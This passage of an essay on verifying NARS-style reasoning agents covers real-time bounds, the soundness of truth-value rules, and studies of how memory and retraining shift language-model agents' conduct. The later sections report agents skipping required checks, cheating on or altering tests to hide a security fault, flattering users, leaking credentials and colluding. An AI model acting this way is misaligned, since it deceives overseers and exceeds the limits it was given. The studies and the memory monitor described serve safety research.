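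Hammer and Lofthouse did this in a small test. A neural network identified drawn shapes and passed on their types and whether they were filled, and ONA also received their relative positions. ONA then had to answer questions such as "What is left of the unfilled circle?" It answered correctly 80 per cent of the time within 50 inference steps. If each step takes one cycle of 10 milliseconds, 50 steps take half a second. (A whole trial, with 200 input events, took 9 seconds.)

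The test consisted of ten trials. If each counted as one question, eight correct answers would be compatible with a true success rate between about 44 and 97 per cent. We also can't tell from the result how long ONA would have needed to answer the other 20 per cent correctly, or how it would have done with a memory full of a year's unrelated experience.

Two systems with bounded cycles can also need very different numbers of cycles to solve the same problem. In another of Hammer and Lofthouse's tests, the system had to undo a screw without a screwdriver, which it could do by melting a toothbrush and reshaping it. ONA consistently found this solution within 30 steps, while the older OpenNARS often needed 100,000 or more. At 10 milliseconds a step, 30 steps take 0.3 seconds and 100,000 take about 17 minutes.

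They also ran ONA for 24 hours on Pong, a video game in which the player moves a bat to hit a ball. ONA hit the ball 156.6 times for every miss, so it was too late or in the wrong place for about one ball in 158. That is very good for a game, but a good average isn't enough in the "hard real-time" domains that Musliner (1995) describes, such as aircraft control and medical monitoring, where a single missed deadline may be catastrophic.

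### Reserving time for urgent reactions

One way to meet such deadlines is to separate urgent reactions from the rest of the system. Parson and Blank (1989), in *Automatic versus controlled processing*, did this in PRIOPS, a program made of rules that each act when certain conditions hold. Nobody can calculate the response time of most rule-based programs in advance, because a rule may have to compare each new fact with every stored fact, and the number of stored facts keeps growing.

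PRIOPS puts its urgent rules in an "automatic" partition. These rules contain no open-ended loops, and they store only the latest item of each kind, so a new temperature reading, for example, overwrites the previous one. The compiler can then calculate the longest time any of them could take. Search, planning and learning go into a "controlled" partition, for which Parson and Blank give no time limit.

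In one example, a robot has temperature sensors. An automatic rule turns it away from dangerous heat, while slower controlled rules send it to inspect unusually warm places. The automatic rule can interrupt the controlled ones but may have to wait for other urgent rules. If a rule takes 1 millisecond to run and other rules of equal or higher priority can occupy the processor for up to 100 milliseconds, the rule's worst-case response time is 101 milliseconds.

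This bounds the time to a particular response, not just the time for a cycle. If the designer already knows the correct response, it also bounds the time to a correct response. The small fixed program that opens the greenhouse vents at 34°C is an example. The method assumes that someone can identify the urgent situations in advance and write a rule for each, and that the sensors don't deliver readings faster than the rules can process them.

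The automatic partition keeps no history, so the same reading should always produce the same reaction. But in PRIOPS the controlled partition can set the temperature limits and disable reactions, so a designer who wants a guarantee that holds for every history has to prevent learning from changing the limits or which reactions are enabled.

PRIOPS can also learn new automatic rules. In *A Real-time Computational Substrate for Embedded Intelligent Systems* (Parson, 1990), a program searched a maze and found the exit in 566 moves, at 1.6 seconds a move. It then turned the route into 116 automatic rules, and on the next run it escaped in 104 moves, at 0.33 seconds a move.

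Both times are averages, but the new rules weaken the worst-case bound. The response time of an urgent rule includes the time for all rules of equal or higher priority, so each rule learned at those levels can lengthen it. Parson's learned rules had a higher priority than the built-in rules for fleeing from an opponent in the maze. To keep the original bound, the designer would have to give learned rules a lower priority than the emergency rules, or limit the number of learned rules and allow time for them from the start.

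### Preparing before the deadline

An agent can also do some of its work before the deadline. artint.info's *Agent Design Space* defines bounded rationality as deciding on the best action an agent can find within its computational limits. In an anytime version of this approach, a learning agent keeps several courses of action in preparation and revises them as its knowledge and resources change, so that it can start one immediately when it needs to.

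A greenhouse controller of this kind could work out on a cool morning what to do if the vents jam at noon. The approach suits a system under AIKR because it doesn't require knowledge or computing time to stay the same. But the agent must have learned enough to anticipate the situation. If nothing in the controller's experience suggests that vents can jam, it won't have a plan ready. The time to a useful response therefore depends on the agent's history.

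### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, prove something about the quality of responses as well as their timing. They point out that a chess program might be certain to find the right move but take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They therefore look for the best program that a particular machine can run, instead of the best action in each situation. A program l* is bounded-optimal for a machine M and a set of environments E if

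l* = argmax V(l, M, E),

where l ranges over all the programs M can run, and V is the average score that a program achieves in those environments. A computer with finite memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one must be best. Finding it is usually much harder, and Russell and Subramanian admit that they can't name the best chess program for a computer with 8 megabytes of memory.

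They can find the best program in simpler cases, such as a machine that reads the address on each letter and has to sort it before the next one arrives. Suppose the machine has three procedures for reading an address. The fast one takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2, the medium one takes 5 seconds and has a quality of 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds and has a quality of 0.7. At the deadline, the machine uses the answer from the best procedure it has completed. The table gives the average quality for four programs, counting the quality as 0 if no procedure is complete.

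| Program | Deadline equally likely at any time from 0 to 10 seconds | Always 4 seconds | Always 6 seconds | Always 8 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Medium | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Fast, then medium | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Russell and Subramanian prove that when the deadline is known, the best program is the highest-quality single procedure that finishes in time. When the deadline varies as in the second column, no sequence of these procedures scores more than 0.25. Two programs in the table reach that score, so both are optimal. But if the deadline is instead always 4 seconds, one scores 0.2 and the other scores 0.

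The proof makes strong assumptions. The designer must know the machine, the running time and average quality of each procedure, and how likely each deadline is. The proof also assumes that after every decision, the environment resets to a state drawn at random from a fixed distribution and the agent clears its memory. An earlier letter therefore can't affect how the machine sorts the next one, whereas NARS carries what it has learned from one task to another. Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker kind of optimality, asymptotic bounded optimality, and construct programs that achieve it whatever the time constraints. The designer then doesn't need to know the deadlines, but still needs a description of the tasks.

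### What forgetting costs

ONA doesn't need these assumptions because it guarantees much less, and it forgets information to stay within its time limit. A memory of B bits has at most 2ᴮ states, so no finite system can preserve every difference between an unlimited number of possible histories. What ONA forgets depends on what else it has experienced and in what order, which is how two copies given the same three inputs could end up with different concepts.

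The limit on links can also cause ONA to discard its record that an action doesn't work. When an outcome has too many links, ONA removes those with the lowest expectation. If an action has failed nine times and never succeeded, the link that records this has a frequency of 0, a confidence of 0.9 and an expectation of only 0.05, so it will be among the first removed.

The loss matters because, in Hammer and Lofthouse's 2020 design, such a link also stops ONA from trying the operation at random. Once the link is gone, the random trials may start again. A copy that has found many good ways to cool the greenhouse might then repeat a harmful mistake, while a copy that has found only a few still has the record of its failures. This is less likely in ONA as Hammer later describes it, because it makes fewer random trials as it finds better ways to reach the goal.

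A designer could reserve 100 places in memory for warnings that ONA never removes. The cycle would still have a constant time limit because the number of places is fixed. But the designer would have to choose the warnings before deployment, and so could protect only against dangers already known. If ONA chose the warnings itself, its choice would depend on its history.

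## Soundness of the inference rules

ONA could finish every cycle on time and still draw conclusions that its evidence doesn't support. But its inference rules are part of the design and learning doesn't change them, so a designer can examine them before deployment.

In classical logic, a sound rule never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. If all robins are birds and all birds are animals, then all robins are animals. Wang (2021), in *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning*, explains that most AI research on reasoning relies on correct knowledge and valid rules to guarantee correct conclusions. NARS can't guarantee this because it never knows for certain that its premises are correct. It also generalizes from examples, and accurate examples can still lead to a false generalization.

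NAL therefore uses a different standard, in which a truth-value measures how far a statement agrees with the system's own experience, and a rule is acceptable if it assigns the conclusion no more support than the premises provide. We can call this experience-grounded soundness, after Wang's "experience-grounded semantics". By this standard, a conclusion can be right to draw even if it turns out to be false. *A General Theory of Intelligence* makes the same point about human errors, which we usually recognize by comparing a conclusion with what happened later.

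The standard requires a definition of evidence. In NAL, a black raven is positive evidence that ravens are black, and a raven of another colour is negative evidence. Properties that the two terms share, or fail to share, also count. A white shoe is not evidence either way. In classical logic, "ravens are black" is equivalent to "things that aren't black aren't ravens", so a white shoe, which confirms the second statement, seems to confirm the first too. Wang's lecture notes, *Syntax and Semantics*, explain that NAL avoids this paradox because equivalent statements need not have the same evidence.

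### Deduction, induction and revision

Wang's *Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL) Specification* (2010) gives each rule a function that calculates the conclusion's truth-value from those of the premises. The table shows three of these functions.

| Rule | First premise (f₁, c₁) | Second premise (f₂, c₂) | Conclusion | Frequency | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deduction | M → P | S → M | S → P | f₁f₂ | f₁f₂c₁c₂ |
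| Induction | M → P | M → S | S → P | f₁ | f₂c₁c₂ / (f₂c₁c₂ + k) |
| Revision | S → P | S → P, from other evidence | S → P | (f₁w₁ + f₂w₂) / (w₁ + w₂) | (w₁ + w₂) / (w₁ + w₂ + k) |

In the last row, w₁ and w₂ are the amounts of evidence behind the two premises. We can calculate each from its premise's confidence c with w = kc/(1 − c). The examples below use k = 1.

Suppose NARS has the beliefs that birds fly, with truth-value (0.9, 0.9), and that robins are birds, with (1, 0.9). By deduction, it derives that robins fly, with frequency 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and confidence 0.9 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73. The frequencies affect the confidence because a negative premise gives no support to the conclusion. If penguins don't fly and flying things have wings, we still don't know whether penguins have wings, so the formula gives this conclusion a confidence of 0.

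For induction, suppose NARS has the beliefs that robins fly and that robins are birds, both with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9. It derives that birds fly, with frequency 1 and confidence 0.81/1.81 = 0.45. A single induction cannot produce a confidence above 0.5, because one example counts as at most one unit of evidence.

To illustrate revision, suppose swallows, like robins, provide 0.81 units of evidence that birds fly, while penguins provide 0.81 units against. NARS pools all three and concludes that birds fly, with frequency 2/3 and confidence 2.43/3.43 = 0.71.

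### Where the formulas come from

The revision formula follows directly from adding up evidence. For most other rules, Wang decides what the conclusion should be when every value in the premises is 0 or 1. He then writes this as a formula using "and", "or" and "not", and extends it to values between 0 and 1 by replacing "x and y" with x × y.

Checking a rule at extreme values is a good way to catch unsoundness. For example, NARS can weakly infer from "robins are birds" that birds are robins, since the two statements share their positive evidence. If the rule copied that evidence to the conclusion, certainty that robins are birds would produce certainty that birds are robins. Wang rejects that version and uses a function that limits the conclusion's confidence to 0.5.

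However, the results for extreme values don't determine the results for values in between. Taking the smaller of x and y gives the same result as multiplying them when each is 0 or 1, but for 0.9 and 0.9 it gives 0.9 instead of 0.81. Wang multiplies because he assumes that the values are independent. A designer can prove that a program multiplies correctly, but not that multiplication was the only reasonable choice.

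Ben Goertzel, who developed a rival system called Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), uses probability theory to criticize the functions. PLN was partly inspired by NARS but also estimates how common each term is. In *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024), Goertzel says that NAL's frequency for induction "differs drastically" from anything a statistician would calculate.

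Suppose that 20 per cent of the animals in a park are birds, 2 per cent are robins and 30 per cent can fly, and that all the robins fly. Robins then make up a tenth of the birds. PLN assumes that the other birds fly as often as all the animals that are not robins, about 29 per cent, and calculates that 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.29 = 36 per cent of birds fly. NARS uses only the robins and gets a frequency of 1 for "birds fly".

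Wang's account of NAL suggests an answer. The frequency of 1 summarizes the evidence so far and isn't an estimate of the share of birds that fly. The low confidence shows how little evidence there is. NARS also can't rely on having figures for how common everything is, since under AIKR it may receive new terms. Goertzel himself points out that such figures depend on context. Cats are more common than hydrogen atoms in everyday conversation, but not in physics. I think this is a good defence of the induction formula as a record of evidence, but it doesn't show that NARS will make good predictions where base rates are known and matter.

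Goertzel also suspects that NARS relies on hidden independence assumptions. Wang states the assumption openly and says that premises satisfy it when they come from separate evidence. But separate evidence isn't always enough. If NARS believes, from separate observations, that penguins are birds, with (1, 0.9), and that birds fly, with (0.9, 0.9), it concludes that penguins fly, with (0.9, 0.73). That conclusion is wrong because penguins aren't typical birds. If NARS then gets ten units of direct evidence that penguins don't fly, revision lowers the frequency to 0.19.

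Despite these differences, Goertzel finds that the product of frequency and confidence is often similar in the two systems when PLN has little information about how common the terms are. But his deduction formula for NARS differs from the one in Wang's specification and seems to come from an earlier version. With premises of frequency 0.7, the specification's formulas give about half the product that Goertzel's do. Anyone verifying an implementation therefore has to state which version of NAL it should follow.

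### Checking the formulas in the program

Once the designer has chosen a version, testing the formulas is fairly easy. Wang's web page *Implementations and Demonstrations* has a Prolog program with the inference rules for NAL's first six layers, without NARS's memory or control mechanism. It also has a spreadsheet of the truth-value functions from his 2013 book. A tester could give thousands of random premises to both ONA and one of these references, and investigate every difference in the results.

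The choice of test cases matters. *DriftScript* shows the output of a modified version of ONA that combined "robin → bird" and "bird → animal", both with (1, 0.9), and got a confidence of 0.81. This matches Wang's formula, but it would also match a program that wrongly left out the frequencies and calculated c₁c₂. A premise with a frequency of 0.9 would expose the mistake, because the right answer is then 0.73. (*DriftScript* also reports 106 successful tests, but those were for its compiler and not for the inference rules.)

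A proof could cover all premises at once. The functions are short and contain no loops, so the main difficulty is rounding, which matters for the claim that confidence never reaches 1. With exact arithmetic, we can prove this claim by invariant. If both premises have a confidence below 1, deduction multiplies numbers that are at most 1, induction gives at most 0.5, and revision gives w/(w + 1), which is below 1 for any finite amount of evidence.

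But 64-bit arithmetic rounds 10¹⁶/(10¹⁶ + 1) to exactly 1, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds confidence to 1 at about 17 million units of evidence. If a belief did reach a confidence of 1, Wang's revision formula would never change it again. A user might also enter such a belief directly. Wang's grammar forbids this, but the range *DriftScript* gives for confidence includes 1, so a tester should check how the program handles that value.

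A programmer can prevent the problem by capping confidence at 0.99, for example. Revision then no longer adds up evidence exactly, because the system treats a thousand successes as 99. The advantage is that after a thousand successes, 69 failures are enough to bring the frequency down to 0.5, whereas without the cap it would take a thousand.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Revision should pool evidence only from separate sources. If NARS derived the same conclusion twice from one observation and then pooled the results, its confidence would rise without any new evidence. To prevent this, NARS numbers every input and attaches to each belief a stamp listing the inputs the belief depends on. In the robin example, the stamp of the answer lists inputs 1 and 2. Hammer and Lofthouse let ONA combine two beliefs only if their stamps have no number in common.

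If stamps could be any length, it would be easy to prove that this check works. Each new belief's stamp would contain every number from its premises' stamps, so two beliefs with no number in common would have no evidence in common. But stamps have a maximum length, so when NARS combines two beliefs, it takes numbers alternately from their stamps and drops those that don't fit.

Suppose a stamp holds four numbers, and NARS combines a belief based on inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 with one based on 5, 6, 7 and 8. The new stamp is 1, 5, 2, 6. If another belief in the same statement depends on input 3, the check finds no overlap and NARS counts input 3 twice. Wang considers this undesirable but inevitable under AIKR.

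A designer could close the gap by marking every stamp that has lost a number and preventing the system from combining beliefs with marked stamps. The system could still add each new input as it arrived, because no older stamp can contain a number that was just issued. But it would have to ignore a lot of good evidence that it had derived indirectly, and its best-supported beliefs would be the most affected. Alternatively, the designer could accept the gap, and a tester could measure it by keeping complete records outside the system and counting how often the short stamps miss an overlap.

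Even a complete stamp shows only which inputs a belief depends on, not where those inputs came from. When a user enters the same sentence ten times, NARS treats each copy as separate evidence.

### Adding up evidence

We can test revision by entering the two earlier bodies of evidence about crows in either order and checking that the result is (6/7, 14/15). We can prove it correct in general by converting confidence into amounts of evidence, adding them and converting back. But checking the function doesn't ensure that the right evidence goes into it.

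ONA, for instance, records a provisional failure with every prediction, because Hammer and Lofthouse did not want to set a deadline for deciding that a prediction has failed. Suppose a provisional failure counts as half a unit of evidence and a success as one unit. After ten successes in ten attempts, the link's frequency is 10/15 = 0.67 instead of 1. The revision function adds the evidence correctly, but the frequency no longer equals the proportion of attempts that succeeded.

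There appears to be no published machine-checked proof (one whose every step a computer has verified) about NAL or PLN. *Paraconsistent Foundations for Probabilistic Reasoning, Programming and Concept Formation* (2020) derives PLN's simplest truth-values from another logic, but its mathematical argument is about the theory and doesn't verify a program. Researchers have used the proof assistant Isabelle to check results about a logic that tolerates contradictions, so similar work on NAL seems possible. The limits on confidence would probably be the easiest place to start.

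### A sound chain that ends in harm

Suppose all these checks succeed and NARS is looking after the greenhouse. Someone has filled tank 2 with weedkiller, but the tank is still labelled "fertilizer". A gardener reads the label and tells NARS that spraying from tank 2 is spraying fertilizer. NARS already believes that spraying fertilizer leads to healthy plants. Both beliefs have a truth-value of (1, 0.9), so NARS deduces with confidence 0.81 that spraying from tank 2 leads to healthy plants.

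NARS also has the goal of healthy plants, with a desire-value of (1, 0.9). From this it derives the goal of spraying from tank 2, with a confidence of 0.73 and an expectation of 0.86. If the threshold is 0.5, NARS sprays the weedkiller and kills the plants, even though it has applied every rule correctly and counted no evidence twice.

A threshold of 0.9 would have prevented this, but it fails if enough people read the label. If ten gardeners report the same thing, NARS pools their reports, which raises its confidence in the false belief to 90/91 and the expectation of spraying to just over 0.9. The ten reports have different numbers, so the stamps don't show that they all come from one wrong label.

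NARS might even have a record of the weedkiller delivery in its memory. Sound rules would let it infer from that record that the label may be wrong, but they don't determine which beliefs it selects. If the record has a low priority, NARS may act before selecting it.

Harm can also result when all the inputs are true. Xu describes a system that can press a button. Overall, pressing is followed by no pain 90 per cent of the time, but when a light is on, it leads to pain 70 per cent of the time. The user wants the system to avoid pain and, following a common convention, enters the goal "not hurt". Since pressing usually leads to "not hurt", the system derives the goal of pressing. When the light comes on, the system also has a reason not to press, but that reason is weaker because it rests on a frequency of 70 per cent instead of 90. The system may therefore press the button while the light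 is on, when pressing usually leads to pain.

Xu finds no fault in the inference, which is coherent if the user wanted to bring about the absence of pain. But "not hurt" can also mean that pain is something to avoid, and that gives no reason to press a button merely because pain rarely follows. Xu therefore adds "anti-goals" for events to avoid, and a separate operation for actively preventing them. In four small simulations, the system first tried pressing and not pressing, then learned when to do each. The simulations tested the idea, but not in a full NARS.

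Xu also questions the functions that calculate desire-values, which Wang's book doesn't fully specify. Some earlier work used c₁c₂ for the confidence of a derived goal, but Xu argues for using the deduction formula. If a belief has a truth-value of (0.7, 0.9) and the goal has a desire-value of (1, 0.9), the derived goal has an expectation of 0.66 under the older formula and 0.61 under Xu's. With a threshold of 0.65, the system would act under the older formula but not under Xu's.

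### Model checking an agent's decisions

Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues verify a different kind of agent, the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, which has goals, beliefs about its situation, and plans that a programmer wrote for achieving those goals. They use model checking, in which a program searches every situation a system could get into for one that violates a stated property.

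An aircraft agent might have a plan to turn away whenever it believes that another aircraft is approaching. The model checker tries every combination of true and false for the beliefs that come from the sensors, at every step, so it doesn't need to simulate the aircraft's surroundings. Ten such beliefs give 1,024 combinations at each step. If the checker finds no violation, the agent always chooses to turn when it believes that another aircraft is approaching. But if the radar misses the other aircraft, the agent flies straight on and the verified property still holds, because the property concerns only what the agent does given its beliefs.

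This is similar to experience-grounded soundness, but it also covers the agent's choice of action. Sound inference rules don't determine which inference NARS makes, or therefore what it decides to do. Model checking can cover the choice of action because the agent's plans are fixed. As Hammer and Lofthouse point out, the user always provides a BDI agent's plans, while NARS can learn its own and stores them as beliefs. A model checker could examine the plans NARS has now, but the result might not apply to plans it learns later.

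We could still verify ONA's decision procedure without knowing its plans. For example, it would be useful to prove that ONA executes an operation only when a link with an expectation above the threshold recommends it in the present situation. We would learn less from this than from the aircraft result, because ONA can be wrong about what its own actions lead to as well as about the situation. The aircraft agent can be wrong about whether another aircraft is approaching, but its programmer has already decided what to do if one is. The property also fails in the design that Hammer and Lofthouse describe, because ONA tries operations at random before it knows what they do. The designer would have to turn these trials off or limit them to operations that are harmless in every situation.

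## How far experience has changed the conduct of existing systems

The impossibility argument relies on the claim that systems with the same design behave differently after different experiences. An experimenter can test this by giving copies of one system different histories and then putting them all in the same situation. If the copies act differently, history is the likely cause, provided that the experimenter changed nothing else and the differences are larger than would be expected by chance. Many published experiments meet only some of these conditions.

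### ONA in three games

Hammer compared ONA with Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation. He ran each program ten times on every task, for 10,000 steps a run, and gave both the same descriptions of the game, such as "the ball is to the left".

| Task | Measure | ONA | Q-learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Space Invaders | Hits per shot | 0.86 | 0.85 |
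| Pong | Share of balls hit | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Pong without the "stop" operation | Share of balls hit | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Robot in a grid | Food items collected | 91 | 87 |

With the same default settings, ONA learned to shoot when it was lined up with an alien in one game and to chase a ball with a bat in another, Pong. But experience wasn't the only difference between the games. Hammer also gave ONA different operations in each, which are part of the design, and set a lower rate of random trials in Pong.

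Runs of the same game make a better comparison, because only the random seed changed. In Pong, the bat keeps moving until the program uses "stop". Seven of the ten ONA runs learned to stop the bat in line with the ball, and three didn't. If those three did as badly as Q-learning, the other seven must have hit about 88 per cent of balls. Copies of one program therefore acquired different skills from the same amount of play. With only ten runs, the true share that fail to learn "stop" could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The seed determined both the starting positions in the game and ONA's own random trials, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from each.

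The design also mattered. Q-learning consistently failed to learn "stop" because its table covers only the current situation and action, while the bat's movement depends on an earlier action. In Space Invaders, where this problem doesn't arise, ONA learned at a similar pace in its ten runs. All these experiments measure skill, so they don't show whether experience made ONA safer or more dangerous.

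### Text in the present context

We have more evidence about the safety of language-model agents, programs that use a large language model to choose their actions. A language model is a neural network that predicts text, and its weights are the numbers it learned in training. After release, experience can affect an agent through the text in its current context (what the model reads before it answers), through stored memory that it reads in later sessions, or through further training that changes the weights. If the weights stay fixed, we can count them as part of the design.

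Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after another activity. In one experiment, models from different companies debated moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests. Each pair of models debated 60 questions three times. Afterwards, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7 per cent of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9 per cent. Choosing risky requests that one model had accepted and the other had refused made changes more likely.

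In another experiment, the models answered 51 political survey questions before and after reading long political texts or doing their own research. Grok 4 changed 27.2 per cent of its answers after reading. GPT-5 changed 13.5 per cent after reading but only 1.7 per cent after research.

The main comparison has no control in which a model answers the same question twice, so some of these changes could be due to chance. GPT-5's 1.7 per cent suggests that chance has little effect on its stated political views, but chance may affect its actions more. When GPT-5 had to choose an action that implied a political view, its choice changed in 10.1 per cent of cases after reading and in 9.9 per cent after research, even though reading had changed its stated views far more than research had.

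Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, studied how a history of rewards affects a model's behaviour. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use a coding tool for mathematics. They then gave it easy problems that it could solve without the tool, added the results to its prompt, and tested it on hard problems. Over five rounds, its use of the tool on hard problems fell from 57.3 to 17.2 per cent, and its accuracy from 59.2 to 45.2 per cent. The published percentages are all consistent with a test set of 157 problems.

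This adaptation was bad by the experiment's own rewards. The experiment deducted 0.5 units more for using the tool than for working without it, and awarded 5 units for a correct answer to a hard problem. Per hard problem, the agent saved about 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 units by using the tool less often and lost 0.14 × 5 = 0.7 units by giving fewer correct answers. The weights were fixed, so the text in the prompt caused the change, apart from any sampling noise. But the baseline had no history. A control with an equally long history of hard problems would have shown whether the change came from the easy successes or just from the longer prompt.

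An operator can remove this kind of history by starting a new conversation, unless the agent has saved some of it.

### Stored memory

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work on ordinary software problems for three rounds and save a summary of the strategies it used. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4 per cent with the saved strategies in its context. The comparison was with an agent that had no memory, so part of the drop could have come from having extra text in the prompt, whatever its content.

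They also followed a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test queries after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one simulated history and ten queries.

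Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, provide the control that Shao's coding experiment lacked. They tested eight models in 105 scenarios, with either neutral memories or memories that suggested a trait irrelevant to the task, such as impatience or concern about cost. The models chose worse tool settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83 with the biased memories, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with the neutral ones. The content of the memories therefore had a much larger effect than their presence. The scenarios were a stress test, so these rates don't measure how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

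In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) made the most careful attempt to isolate the effect of history. They gave an office assistant about 4,000 routine tasks from a simulated medical practice. Every 200 tasks, they took a snapshot of its memory and tested the snapshot with the same 40 requests, without letting the tests alter the memory. They also had the same model answer each request with no memory.

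An answer given with memory counted as a violation only if it was unsafe, the answer without memory was safe, and the unsafe content came from something in memory. For example, the assistant might use one patient's records in a reply to another. Keeping the requests fixed was important because violations can also accumulate when the inputs change. On a real mailbox from Enron, they accumulated even for an assistant with no memory, since the emails became more frequent and more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

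The violation rate rose to between about 0.3 and 0.5 with memory systems that search widely through old records, both in the medical practice and in a simulated university office. Most of this rise remained when Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled the tasks, so the content of the assistant's experience mattered more than its order. However, shuffling greatly reduced the effect for one system that arranges memories in a tree.

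The 40 requests came from a pool that had already caused at least one memory system to fail, so these rates are not estimates of how often assistants fail in practice. Randomly chosen requests gave lower rates but the same upward trend. The measure also leaves out any cases in which memory prevented a violation, so it can't show whether memory did more harm than good.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that work directly on a developer's computer. They used 20 tasks and added as many as 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of unrelated routine notes to the agent's memory. In all seven combinations of model and platform, agents exposed passwords or other credentials more often as the notes grew longer. GPT-5.4 levelled off at two tasks in 20 on one platform and reached six on the other, so the software around the model also affected the result.

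### The same model after different harmless experiences

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) let agents write their own notes during harmless work, then tested the agents in new sessions with and without the notes. The table gives some of their results for Anthropic's Claude models.

| Earlier experience | Later test | Model | Without memory | With notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
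| User waives confirmation for minor coding chores | Acts without a necessary check (300 high-stakes scenarios) | Sonnet 4.6 | Under 1% | 66–81% |
| Same | Same | Opus 4.7 | Under 1% | 35–58% |
| User asks for kindness after a painful event | Prefers the user's poem when it is the weaker one (200 pairs) | Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 55% |
| User complains that earlier feedback was too soft | Finds flaws in sound arguments (40 arguments) | Opus 4.7 | About 1% | 60% |
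| Agent correctly updates outdated software tests in ten sessions | Cheats to pass tests that contradict the specification (348 tasks) | Opus 4.8 | 29% | 74% |
| Same | Same | Fable 5 | 18% | 19% |

The experiments on kindness and criticism come close to the ideal of giving identical systems different histories. Each model used the same kind of memory in both experiments, but requests for kindness made it more lenient and complaints about soft feedback made it harsher. Extra text in the prompt can't by itself explain changes in opposite directions. The scenarios in the first two rows are less representative because Liang and colleagues designed them to reveal harmful effects.

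The notes were often broader than the experience they were based on. One user told Sonnet 4.6 to stop asking for confirmation during a minor chore, and the model wrote that the user generally didn't want it to ask before acting. Another model rated 93 per cent of 599 such notes as broader than the original instruction.

How the agent stored its experience could matter as much as the experience itself. In 50 cases, a correct test revealed a fault in a security check or similar safeguard. When Sonnet 5 had its own notes summarizing earlier test repairs, it changed the test in a way that hid the fault in 82 per cent of trials. It did so in only 1 per cent of trials with a full transcript of the same kind of sessions, and in 3 per cent with no memory.

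### Further training

Shao and colleagues also studied models that change their own weights. In a method called Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. They ran it for 200 steps on two versions of a model with about 7 billion weights. Every 10 steps, they measured how often each version responded safely to a standard set of harmful requests. Safety declined gradually, without a sudden collapse like the one in the customer-service experiment.

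An agent that had trained itself to operate a computer lost some of its caution. It carried out some harmful instructions that it had refused before the training, and clicked on phishing websites that it had previously avoided.

These comparisons show that self-training changed the models' conduct, but they don't show whether the particular experience mattered. To find out, an experimenter would have to train another copy for the same number of steps on different problems. The invented problems contained nothing openly harmful, so the decline may be a side effect of any further training.

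In another test, Shao and colleagues let a program reorganize the steps an agent follows, and the agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. But this changed the agent's design, so the result doesn't show how history affects an agent whose design stays fixed.

### Conduct that stayed stable

Some systems hardly changed after experiences that strongly affected others, but a model that resists one effect of experience may still be susceptible to another. Fable 5 cheated about as often with notes as without them, while Opus 4.8 cheated much more often with them. After users complained about soft feedback, however, Fable 5 found flaws in 54 per cent of sound arguments, compared with at most 4 per cent without memory.

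In the office experiments, the violation rate of an assistant with only short-term memory mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.2, however long its history was. The assistant retrieved only recent records, so old ones couldn't mislead it, but it also lost any useful information they contained.

Experience can also strengthen intended behaviour. Han and colleagues had eight copies of a model repeatedly decide whether to collude, which paid off only if enough joined in. When four participants were enough, reinforcement learning against collusion initially reduced the collusion rate from 76.8 to 35.7 per cent, but the rate then rose over three rounds as the agents saw collusion succeed. When six or eight were needed, early attempts failed, and collusion often fell almost to zero.

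Researchers also trained agents to take a particular side in a negotiation, using examples of better and worse responses. Over six rounds in 87 test scenarios, these agents rarely departed from their side, while untrained copies departed from theirs increasingly often. The trained disposition therefore persisted, although six rounds is a short history.

Shao and colleagues tried to restore safety after it had declined. When they told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, its refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's rate of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, also short of a full recovery.

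Removing the memory works better when the weights haven't changed. Without its notes, Sonnet 4.6 skipped a necessary check in fewer than 1 per cent of trials. But deleting all of an agent's memory also deletes the useful things it has learned. Al-Tawaha and colleagues therefore built a monitor that examines the records an agent has retrieved before the agent answers. The agent then needs to ignore its memory only when the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor detected about 97 per cent of violations in the medical practice and 98 per cent in the university office. Judging from its other scores, roughly half of its alarms were false.

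These results support Wang's view that experience can greatly change what a system does. They don't show that experience generally matters more than design, since the same experience had very different effects on different models and memory systems. Designers can prevent some of the changes by choosing a narrower memory or a more resistant model, but none of the experiments showed a model to be stable in every respect.

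### What carries over to NARS

Language models do most of their learning before release. A newly released model already tends to refuse harmful requests and to ask before doing something risky, and later experience changes these tendencies. If the weights haven't changed, an operator can restore the original tendencies by clearing the memory.

NARS has no trained tendencies of this kind, so clearing its memory removes its bad habits, but also its skills and any goals it received as input. The operator could restore an earlier snapshot instead, but the system's history shaped that snapshot too. Experience probably accounts for a larger share of conduct in NARS than in a language-model agent, but we can't work out how much larger from the percentages for language models.

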